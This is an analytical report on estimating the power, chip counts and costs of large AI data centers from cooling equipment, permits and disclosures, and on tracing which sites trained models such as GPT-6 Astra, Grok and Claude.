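The state's figure for May and Cleanview's differ by 13. Both could be right if more turbines arrived between the two counts, or if the state left out units that were not ready to run. The June court filings are much closer to Cleanview's count but slightly lower, despite coming a month later, so either Cleanview counted a few objects that were not turbines or the filings used older information. Even so, one satellite image gave a better idea of the fleet than the plaintiffs had a week earlier.

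The October 30 ruling could make such counts easier. Mississippi has to open permit applications for large stationary sources to public comment, but companies don't file applications for turbines that the state treats as mobile. If the ruling stands and regulators follow it, companies will have to disclose the number and size of the turbines in similar fleets before installing them. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, though.

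### Limits of the records

Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources about future plans, but a company with a permit may build late, build less than it allows, or not build at all. At Southaven, supply problems were still delaying the permitted turbines four months after the state issued the permit.

Requests for grid power are less reliable evidence than permits, because a request commits a company to little. A developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project and then build wherever power is available first. Anyone who adds up the requests will count that project several times. Public records rarely show how often this happens, since utilities usually keep customers' names confidential.

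Figures for even a single site can differ widely. For Colossus 2, xAI first asked MLGW for 260 MW, and the two later discussed options of up to 1.1 GW. By May 2025 xAI had not made a final request. Cleanview writes that MLGW was studying these options, but MLGW said in an update that it had not begun a study. A forecast using the highest figure would have added 1.1 GW of grid demand for a site that was taking no power from the grid a year later.

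That site is also the clearest example of how on-site power does not appear in grid records. MLGW has no authority over generation "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the connection. In May 2025 it reported that Colossus 2 was using no significant electricity and had only a small domestic gas line. An analyst who read only MLGW's records in the following year could have mistaken the site for a warehouse, while turbines in another state were supplying it with power.

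Other documents can partly fill this gap. SpaceX's IPO filing disclosed an agreement to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion. Cleanview found that Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines, had committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, or 67% of its order book. Such figures show that a company is acquiring a lot of generating capacity, but not necessarily where it will install the turbines.

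Governments differ in what they publish. Many places have no equivalent of Virginia's list of data center permits. Epoch AI finds that some sites have no permits online, so the lack of an online permit is poor evidence that nobody is building. Ireland publishes planning files, industrial emissions licenses and documents on grid connection policy, according to UnGovr, but an analyst has to learn a different set of registers there.

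Uneven publication of records also distorts maps of the industry. The three counties that UnGovr names for its parcel records (Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax) are all in Virginia. Virginia has an exceptional number of data centers, but a tracker that relies on public records will also find a larger share of Virginia's data centers than of those in a state that keeps its files on paper.

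## Estimating power and computing capacity from visible equipment

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and a data center's cooling system has to be large enough to remove it. Analysts can therefore use the capacity of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI has built one model that estimates power in megawatts from visible cooling equipment and another that estimates the number of chips from that power.

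### From fans to megawatts

The cooling model that Epoch AI uses has five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit. Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers need different formulas, because a tower evaporates water and so removes far more heat per fan.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one. The diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit also help.
3. Predict how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to data, to relate capacity to these visible features. For an air-cooled chiller, the main input is the number of fans.
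4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by the cooling overhead. The result is IT power.
5. Multiply IT power by the peak PUE. The result is facility power.

As formulas, the last two steps are:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is the ratio of total cooling capacity to IT power. It is more than 1 because power supplies and lights also give off heat, but less than the peak PUE because the cooling system removes less heat than the facility's total power would produce.

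Suppose a site has 60 chillers that can each remove 1.7 MW of heat, about the size implied by SemiAnalysis's count of 119 chillers for 200 MW at Colossus 2. Dividing their total capacity of 102 MW by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives about 93 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 130 MW of facility power. Misidentifying the type of chiller would change the estimate much more than raising the overhead to 1.2, which would lower the IT power only to 85 MW.

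The default peak PUEs (1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies) come mainly from published averages. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, so 1.2 leaves some room for higher PUE on hot days. The 1.4 figure is harder to justify, because the Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, and a peak should be higher than an average. However, SemiAnalysis has used 1.35 for a typical rented data center with recent Nvidia chips, so 1.4 is reasonable if new AI sites are more efficient than the industry as a whole.

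The largest uncertainty is in step 3. The same unit can remove different amounts of heat depending on operating conditions such as air temperature, water temperature and fan speed. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. Analysts can count the towers in an image, but they can't measure fan speed, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Epoch AI therefore has to assume typical settings.

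### The seven towers at Omaha

Epoch AI's model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for the Omaha building with seven cooling towers, each of which has two 5.5 m fans. This is about 30 MW per tower, or 15 MW per fan.

The industry convention is 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permit's flow of 144,480 gallons per minute corresponds to 211.7 MW. The prediction is 0.6% lower. The match is this close partly by luck, because an analyst can't measure a fan that precisely. In an image with 30 cm pixels, a one-pixel error would make a 5.5 m fan measure 5.2 m or 5.8 m. If capacity is proportional to fan area, either error would change the estimate by about 11%.

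The next step, estimating IT power from cooling, works much less well for this site. Google is a hyperscaler, so the cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2, and 210.5 MW of cooling would mean 175 to 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building at Omaha and doesn't explain the difference in its summary of the site.

Google may have installed many more towers than it needs. At their predicted capacity, four of the seven could cool a 79 MW building. The convention may also overstate how much heat the towers remove in practice, because it assumes that they cool the water by 10 °F (5.6 °C). If the water cooled by only 4 °F, the same flow would remove 85 MW.

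The permit therefore confirms that the model can predict the nominal capacity of cooling towers from their fans, but not that nominal capacity is a good guide to the power of the building's computers. Applying the published formula to this building without further evidence would give more than twice the IT power that Epoch AI lists.

### From megawatts to chips

When a company has disclosed the type and number of its chips, an analyst can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling:

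IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip is the power of a whole AI server divided by the number of AI chips in it. IT overhead is the ratio of all IT power to the power of the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose the numbers needed for it.

For most sites the calculation has to run the other way, from IT power to chips:

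Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. This ratio is above 1 because the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking also use power. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI calculates server overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses 1.74 as the product of the two overheads, a figure it derived from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack.

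The final step converts chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The first building at Stargate Abilene is a useful example because its chips are known. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 50,000 GB200 chips and 103 MW of IT power. An analyst who knew only the power and the type of chip, which is rated at 1,200 W per GPU, would estimate 103,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74), or about 49,000 chips. Each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 2.53 times as many as an H100. The actual 50,000 chips therefore equal about 126,000 H100s, close to the 127,000 that Epoch AI lists.

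The calculation works well here because the factor of 1.74 comes from the same kind of server. Google's servers may need a different factor. When Epoch AI estimates the power needs of AI chips worldwide, it multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get facility power. This is higher than the site-level defaults, which give 2.4 for most companies (1.74 × 1.4) and 2.1 for hyperscalers (1.74 × 1.2).

### Inferring the type of chip

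Images don't show which chips are inside a building, so Epoch AI infers the type from the building's owner and opening date. It estimates which chips each company has received over time and assumes that they start running one quarter after they are sold. It therefore assigns a mix of v6e and v7 TPUs, two generations of Google's own AI chip, to a Google building that opens in the first quarter of 2026. It assigns Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025.

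This could become circular, because some of the ownership estimates come from the data center database. The estimates for xAI's chips are based on Epoch AI's analysis of xAI's sites, and those for Amazon's chips are partly based on site analysis too. To avoid this, Epoch AI infers chip types only from ownership data that doesn't depend on the sites.

The type of chip can matter more than the power. Epoch AI assumes the same IT power for all five buildings at Omaha, but very different computing capacities:

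| Omaha building | Start | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apr 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | Nov 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | Jun 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | Jan 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | Jul 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first while using the same power. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with new ones, the building's computing capacity could rise several times over while it looked the same from above.

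Estimates based on chip types can also change while the buildings stay the same. In June 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 65,000 H100-equivalents for the first two Omaha buildings combined. By September, its estimate was 88,000. Over the same period, its projection for the whole site rose from 320,000 to 904,000. Part of that increase probably came from a one-year delay in the opening of the last two buildings, because the model assigns newer chips to buildings that open later.

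### From megawatts to dollars

Epoch AI estimates cost by multiplying IT power by an assumed $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. This gives $9.0 billion for Omaha's 237 MW. The estimated cost is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

Epoch AI applies the same cost per megawatt to every site and year because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. It acknowledges that real costs depend on the hardware, negotiated prices, local wages and tax breaks. Google designs its own chips while Oracle buys Nvidia's, for example, so they are unlikely to pay the same per megawatt. The estimate covers the capital a site needs by the time it opens, though the owner may borrow some of it and repay it years later.

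This kind of cost estimate can't be used to check the power estimate, because it contains the same errors. If Omaha's true IT power were 1.4 times higher, the estimated cost would rise to $12.6 billion.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, apparently including Omaha, and calls its model's predictions for them near-perfect. For other sites, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

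These results may overstate the model's accuracy on new sites. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. The reference values are also partly estimates. A fair test would require sites whose capacity became known after the tuning.

Epoch AI sensibly states a wider uncertainty than the errors it found. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a range of 71 to 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW. This factor covers all its IT power estimates, including those based on company disclosures, so an estimate based on cooling alone may well be less accurate.

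Computing capacity should be more uncertain than power, because the analyst usually has to guess which chips are installed as well. In June 2026, Epoch AI gave 80% ranges for computing capacity of a factor of 1.5 for ordinary sites and 1.3 for sites that had held the record for size. The first range is plausible, but the second is narrower than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI applied to the power of record sites in September. A narrow range makes sense for Colossus 1 and 2, whose owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips, but 1.3 is probably too narrow for record sites without such disclosures.

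### Six estimates for one kind of building

Stargate Abilene has eight buildings of similar size, and Epoch AI found six estimates of the power capacity of each one. Some were reported directly, and others came from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Images of the site also show the substations, chillers and gas turbines, so an analyst can compare power supply with demand.

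Epoch AI judged 147 MW to be the most trustworthy and consistent value, rather than averaging the estimates. That value is only 6% above the lowest estimate and below the middle of the range, which is about 165 MW. At the default peak PUE of 1.4, 147 MW corresponds to 105 MW of IT power.

A later statement from Oracle, which owns the chips, supports the choice. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 MW per building, the figure Epoch AI now uses. Crusoe, the developer, had already reported the same figure, so Oracle's statement mainly shows that the two companies agree and is not a blind test of the estimate.

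The substation's capacity is harder to reconcile with the estimate. Epoch AI describes a 200 MW substation as enough for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW at full load. The substation could be enough if the buildings normally draw about two-thirds of their capacity. Gas turbines could also supply the difference, and five were in place by September 2025. An analyst who knew only the substation's size and assumed it was the only power source would have estimated 100 MW of facility power per building, well below all six estimates.

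### Where the method fails

The worst known error came from step 1, when Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and overestimated the site's power at 1.5 GW. Air-cooled condensers don't evaporate water, so they remove much less heat per fan.

Epoch AI's later figures indicate that the first estimate was three to four times too high. In June 2026, Epoch AI put the Wisconsin building at 450,000 H100-equivalents and Microsoft's similar site in Atlanta, which has 321 MW of IT power, at 370,000. At the same power per H100-equivalent, the Wisconsin building would have about 390 MW. The error is far outside the factor of 1.4, which fairly describes ordinary errors when the analyst has identified the equipment correctly.

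Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans to count, and Epoch AI treats it as outside the scope of the cooling model. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power. For now, analysts have to estimate the capacity of such buildings from permits, company statements and other evidence.

This is a serious gap because Amazon owns the site ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The ranking lists the site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026, more than the average demand of San Diego. If its buildings follow Amazon's standard design, nobody can use this cooling model to check the figure.

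A second tracker offers some support for Epoch AI's estimates. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports, based on Cleanview's own satellite analysis, that the site passed 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates 910 MW of IT power for that month, or about 1,090 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The two agree well if Cleanview's figure refers to facility power. They also roughly agree on the first phase in June 2025, which Cleanview puts at 500 MW and Epoch AI at 398 MW of IT power, or 478 MW of facility power.

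According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 gave about 200 to 500 MW, in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. But the top of that range is two and a half times the bottom, so many other capacities would also have fit. The 300 MW figure is also a weak reference value, because it matches the grid power that xAI requested, and the site also has gas turbines. By November 2025, Epoch AI put the IT power at 340 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility would need 476 MW, which is more than the grid supply but less than the total of about 500 MW with turbines.

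Colossus 1 also shows how a change in cooling equipment can affect an estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power fell from 340 MW in July 2025 to 268 MW in September, then returned to 340 MW in early November. Its estimate of computing capacity fell from 280,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents and recovered at the same time. xAI was replacing its chillers with cooling towers during those months, so the dip probably reflects missing cooling equipment rather than the removal of chips. The site may really have been able to run fewer chips for a while, but anyone who read the figures as a count of chips would have been misled.

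### Pilz and Heim's doubts

In 2024, Pilz and Heim raised doubts about using satellite images to infer the number of chips, their type and their power use. Epoch AI's results make it possible to test those doubts.

Every estimate in the database takes the type of chip from a disclosure or infers it from the owner and the date. Better imagery would not reveal the type, because the chips are indoors.

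They were also largely right about the number of chips. An analyst can estimate that number from an image only after assuming a chip type, and the Omaha buildings show how much the estimate depends on that assumption. The most reliable counts, at Abilene and the two Colossus sites, came from companies.

Earlier doubts about estimating power capacity now look too strong. An analyst who identifies the cooling equipment correctly can often estimate a site's capacity closely enough to distinguish 100 MW from 300 MW. In 2024 there was little public evidence that this was possible. Actual power consumption is harder to estimate, because the same fans can serve a busy building or a half-empty one, and a still image doesn't show their speed.

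Images alone have seldom been enough to estimate even power capacity. Company figures settled the estimate for Abilene, permits helped at Omaha, and at Wisconsin the analysts had to find out what the equipment was. Doubts about estimates from imagery remain reasonable for a country where companies and governments publish nothing, because an analyst there could see the fans but would have few ways to catch a mistake.

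*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes a similar middle position. It rates detecting data center construction with satellite images as highly feasible within a year, citing Pilz and Heim among earlier work, but considers images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. It suggests cooling equipment as a possible way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, a less ambitious use of that equipment than estimating megawatts.

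### How fast the largest sites are growing

The estimates are more useful for measuring growth than for ranking sites. Epoch AI lists six occasions from August 2024 to June 2026 when a site set a new record for IT power:

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 |
| Jun 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
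| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| Jun 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values and found that the record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. At that rate, it doubles every 10 months, with a range of 8 to 13 months. Comparing only the first and last records gives almost the same answer. Power rose fourfold in just over 22 months, doubling every 11 months.

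The confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the individual estimates. To test their effect, Epoch AI randomly shifted the dates and power values 10,000 times, refitting the line each time. Growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI warns that random errors in the dates tend to flatten the line, so the low end of this range may be too low.

A fourfold rise is much larger than the typical error, and an error that affected every site equally would not change the growth rate. Errors specific to one site could still affect it, since three of the six records belong to New Carlisle.

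The order of the largest sites is much less certain. New Carlisle has since become the largest again, followed by Colossus 2 and then Abilene at 824 MW. The first two differ by only 10%, so a fairly ordinary error could reverse their order.

The record for computing capacity has grown faster than the record for power. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing record had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In 1,000 simulations with random errors, the factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. Dividing 3.3 by the growth factor for power, which is also 2.3, suggests that computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This figure is rough because the two trends don't cover exactly the same sites and dates.

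The three sites expected to set records in 2028 (Hyperion, New Carlisle and Microsoft's Wisconsin site) would each have about half the power that the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted a trend that included the planned sites and let the growth rate change partway through, growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, or a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this at most weak evidence of a slowdown. It includes a planned site only once construction has started, and the fastest large projects take less than two years, so a company could still begin a record-breaking site in time for late 2028.

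In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expected a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion to bring the record back to the trend. Hyperion's projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents and 1,676 MW work out to about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly twice the ratio at Colossus 2. The forecast therefore depends on chips that Meta has yet to install, as well as on buildings that satellites can already see.

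## Working out which sites trained which models

A capacity estimate puts a limit on how much computing a site could do, but it doesn't show who used the site or for what. To link a model to a site, an analyst needs information that images only partly provide: who owns the building, who owns the chips, who rents them, what the chips were doing during the training period, and what the developer or its suppliers have said.

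### The attribution chain

Several companies connect the Abilene site to any model trained there. Crusoe built the site and Oracle has a 15-year lease, according to gentic.news' *Stargate Abilene*. Oracle also owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The name "Stargate" doesn't make these roles clear, because it belongs to a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX.

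| Link | What images show | What documents and statements add | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Location, size, construction dates | Owner and tenant | Crusoe built it, Oracle leases it |
| Chips | Cooling and power capacity | Owner, type and number | Oracle owns them |
| User | Nothing | Rental deals, company filings | OpenAI |
| Activity during training | Whether the site was running | Whether it was training a model | Two buildings running in March 2026 |
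| Model | Nothing | Statement by the developer, chip owner or supplier | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |

Uncertainty builds up along the chain. If each of the five links is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only 33%. Analysts are often less sure than they sound when they write that a lab "probably" trained a model at a site because it "probably" rents the chips there.

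A statement from the developer can replace most of the chain of evidence linking a model to a site. If OpenAI says where it trained a model, for example, analysts don't need the lease to make the connection, and they can use images to test the statement.

### How Epoch AI labels uncertain users

Epoch AI's database lists the chip owner and the users separately and marks each name as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The owner is whoever owns the AI hardware, who may not own the building. The users are the AI labs that use the computing power. The three labels rank how certain each name is, but Epoch AI gives no probabilities for them, so readers can't use them in calculations.

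For the Abilene site, the data lists Oracle as the "confident" owner and OpenAI as the "confident" user. For Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, Globaia's copy of the data lists Alibaba as the confident owner but only the likely user. Epoch AI is sure that Google owns the chips at its Omaha site, but lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, as a speculative user. Google could be using them for its own products or for cloud customers.

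Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites it tracks, but a user for only 71. It also names a user for 161 of the 248 individual batches of chips in its records. Users are often missing because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI finds that the arrangement for a particular site, including how much of it each lab gets, is often secret.

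The database has no field for models, which is sensible because even a "confident" user label is evidence of a business relationship, not of a particular training run.

### Could the site have done it?

An analyst can at least check whether a site was large enough. The time a training run takes is:

training time = training operations / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

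A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 17 days at 35% utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so together they perform 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 6.93 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 1.44 million seconds.

Different assumptions change the estimate but not the conclusion. At 25% utilization the run would take 23 days, and at 50% it would take 12. If the developer used 16-bit numbers, which these chips process at half the speed, the run would take 33 days.

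The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, puts that estimate at about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10²⁶. Here is how four well-known sites would have coped in early 2026, using Epoch AI's capacity estimates and 35% utilization:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁶ operations | Days for 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations |
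|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha | 88,000 | 19 | 178 |
| Stargate Abilene | 255,000 | 7 | 62 |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | 6 | 56 |
| New Carlisle | 471,000 | 4 | 33 |

All four sites pass the test easily for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Three also pass comfortably for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra, and the fourth, Omaha, could complete one in about six months. The test alone gives no reason to favor one site over the others.

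Much smaller sites also have enough compute for a large training run. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 18,600 H100-equivalents, or about 15 MW of IT power with the type of chips in Abilene's first two buildings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, enough for about a thousand such runs at once. As its title suggests, the leading labs were not using most of that capacity, so a large AI site may have no connection to any frontier model.

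The test is better at ruling sites out, especially when combined with dates. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the beginning of March 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the first seven buildings there started operating in June 2025, about five months after their roofs were complete. Even if they started a few months earlier than estimated, Amazon could hardly have had enough chips running there in time to train the model. Anthropic therefore almost certainly didn't train Claude 3.7 Sonnet at New Carlisle, although it is the site's user.

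### How many operations a model took

The test also requires the number of training operations, which companies seldom publish. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for this, and many of those are the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. Official disclosures rarely provide both numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range on the form.

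Outside estimates therefore depend on guesses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, states that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

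Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs on the forum LessWrong, revised some figures in a reply to that post. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations each. The guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁶

After Kaplan's statement, Nesov changed the inputs to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens:

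6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3 × 10²⁵

The estimate fell by a factor of four because both inputs shrank. Anthropic has confirmed neither the old inputs nor the new ones, so the new figure is consistent with Kaplan's statement but isn't evidence for it. Nesov also cut the estimated size of the cluster from 50,000 to 25,000 H100s, about a twelfth of New Carlisle's capacity in the second half of 2025.

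Analysts probably overestimate training compute partly because they see a large site and assume that a single training run used all of it. New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100-equivalents after its first seven buildings opened. If Anthropic had used all of them for one 90-day run at 35% utilization, the run would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 16 times as many as most of the 2026 Claude models took.

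Anthropic had earlier told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, which may have encouraged the high estimates.

Kaplan said "most," so there may be exceptions. Nesov points out in reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. An analyst should not use 10²⁶ as an upper limit for a particular Claude model unless Anthropic has said that model is below it.

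Smaller runs also lengthen the list of possible sites. backslashN thinks Kaplan's figures are bad news for proposed agreements to control AI by monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

Nesov's reply is correct, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is low for a large site. Even with 16-bit numbers, a developer could complete such a run in three months with about 30 MW of IT power, and New Carlisle has more than 30 times that.

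### Why training and inference look alike

Inference means running a finished model to answer users. It can use the same chips as training, so outward signs that a building is in operation don't show whether it is doing training or inference.

Project Rainier, the group of Amazon sites that serves Anthropic, handles both training and inference on the same day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that most of its chips handle inference. Anthropic uses some of them for training in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when more customers are using Claude.

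This pattern could support a serious training run. Suppose Anthropic used a quarter of New Carlisle's 300,000 H100-equivalents for eight hours a night. At 35% utilization, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 67 days. A satellite that photographed the site every morning would always miss the hours of training. A night image would show only that the site was running.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers. During this stage, a model spends much of its time writing answers for a program to score, which is the same kind of work it does for customers.

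Electrical measurements might reveal training runs better than satellite images do. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models," Meta's 2024 paper, describes how tens of thousands of GPUs can raise or lower their power use at the same moment during training, changing the data center's load by tens of megawatts. Inference requests arrive at different times, so they should produce a smoother load. A utility with fast meters might therefore recognize a large training run that a satellite passing once a day could not, but utilities don't normally publish such readings.

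### OpenAI and Abilene

The evidence is strongest for Abilene because OpenAI has named both the site and the models. OpenAI stated in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it trained GPT-5.5 at its "flagship Stargate site" there. For GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its largest training run yet used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas.

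The phrase "Stargate site in Texas" is slightly ambiguous because the project has more than one site in the state. Oracle resolved the ambiguity on November 20, 2026, when it said that OpenAI had used Abilene to train GPT-6 Astra. The announcement described another large site, Shackelford, as fully permitted. This account comes from a machine-written DoNews brief, *Oracle完成OpenAI合作所需租金筹集，Abilene园区已投入GPT-6训练*, so it deserves less weight than a statement on Oracle's own website would.

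Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also confirmed the scale of the run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* quotes his figure of "~100K+" but applies it to server racks. At 72 GPUs each, 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million GPUs and draw more than 10 GW, while Abilene has only 824 MW of IT power. Huang must have meant GPUs, which matches what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the newsletter Stratechery. Capacity estimates can reveal a 72-fold error like this one, but they can't prove where a company trained a model.

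Analysts can also check whether a site was operating when a model was trained. The website LifeArchitect.ai estimates in *GPT-6* that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra from about January to July 2026. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. On March 24, Epoch AI counted only two buildings at Abilene as operational, with about 100,000 GPUs between them. Two more looked complete but not fully operational. A run at Abilene on more than 100,000 GPUs at that time would have needed every chip in the two working buildings and some in a third.

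Several explanations are possible. OpenAI may have started with fewer chips and added more in the spring, when Epoch AI's records show another 100,800 GPUs at the site. It may have begun the largest part of the run later than January, which is only an outside estimate. Or the third building may have started operating earlier than overhead images suggested. At 35% utilization, 100,000 of Abilene's first GPUs could perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations in about 62 days, so OpenAI could have finished by mid-July even if it started in mid-May.

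The images are therefore consistent with OpenAI's account but don't strongly confirm it. Analysts often estimate training operations from the number of chips and the length of the run, so if the 9.4 × 10²⁶ figure comes from OpenAI's own statement about its GPUs, the last calculation is partly circular.

OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are not independent sources, and all three benefit from publicity about the project. But they have direct knowledge of different parts of it, and a false statement about a site this large would be risky for Oracle, which has to report to investors. Analysts can reasonably treat the link between Abilene and these two models as established. Extending it to later versions of GPT-6 would require a new statement, because OpenAI may have trained those elsewhere.

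### Grok and Colossus

xAI's early models are almost as easy to place. When the company announced Grok 3 in February 2025, it said that it had trained the model on Colossus. In July 2025, it said that it had used the same cluster, by then with 200,000 GPUs, for Grok 4's reinforcement learning. xAI was the owner of the chips as well as their user, so there was no rental deal to uncover. Colossus 2 was not yet running when Grok 3 came out, so there is no doubt about which site the name meant.

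The physical evidence is consistent with Grok 3 having been trained at Colossus. The first chips there had power by September 2024, five months before the Grok 3 announcement, and the site was large enough to train the model. But as at Abilene, the link between site and model comes from the company's own statements.

The link between site and model is weaker for newer models. SpaceXAI now has two sites called Colossus, and it shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor. Anthropic may also use the first site. *Anthropic & Claude* (Basu Ray, 2026), a research note on Anthropic's finances, lists a "SpaceX Colossus 1 deal" on May 6, 2026 as its latest event. The note is a lead, but it doesn't prove who was using which chips.

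Renting also affects the capacity test. Epoch AI's *Data centers* now lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power, the largest known site by both measures. An estimate of the next Grok model's size based on that total would include chips that SpaceXAI rents to a competitor. Conversely, a lab that owned no building in Memphis could have trained a model there, and an analyst who searched only that lab's own sites would miss it.

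### Claude and New Carlisle

Amazon built the New Carlisle site for a single customer, Anthropic, according to OODA Loop's *At Amazon's Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I*. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. Epoch AI found that this figure fits the seven buildings it had listed as operational since June.

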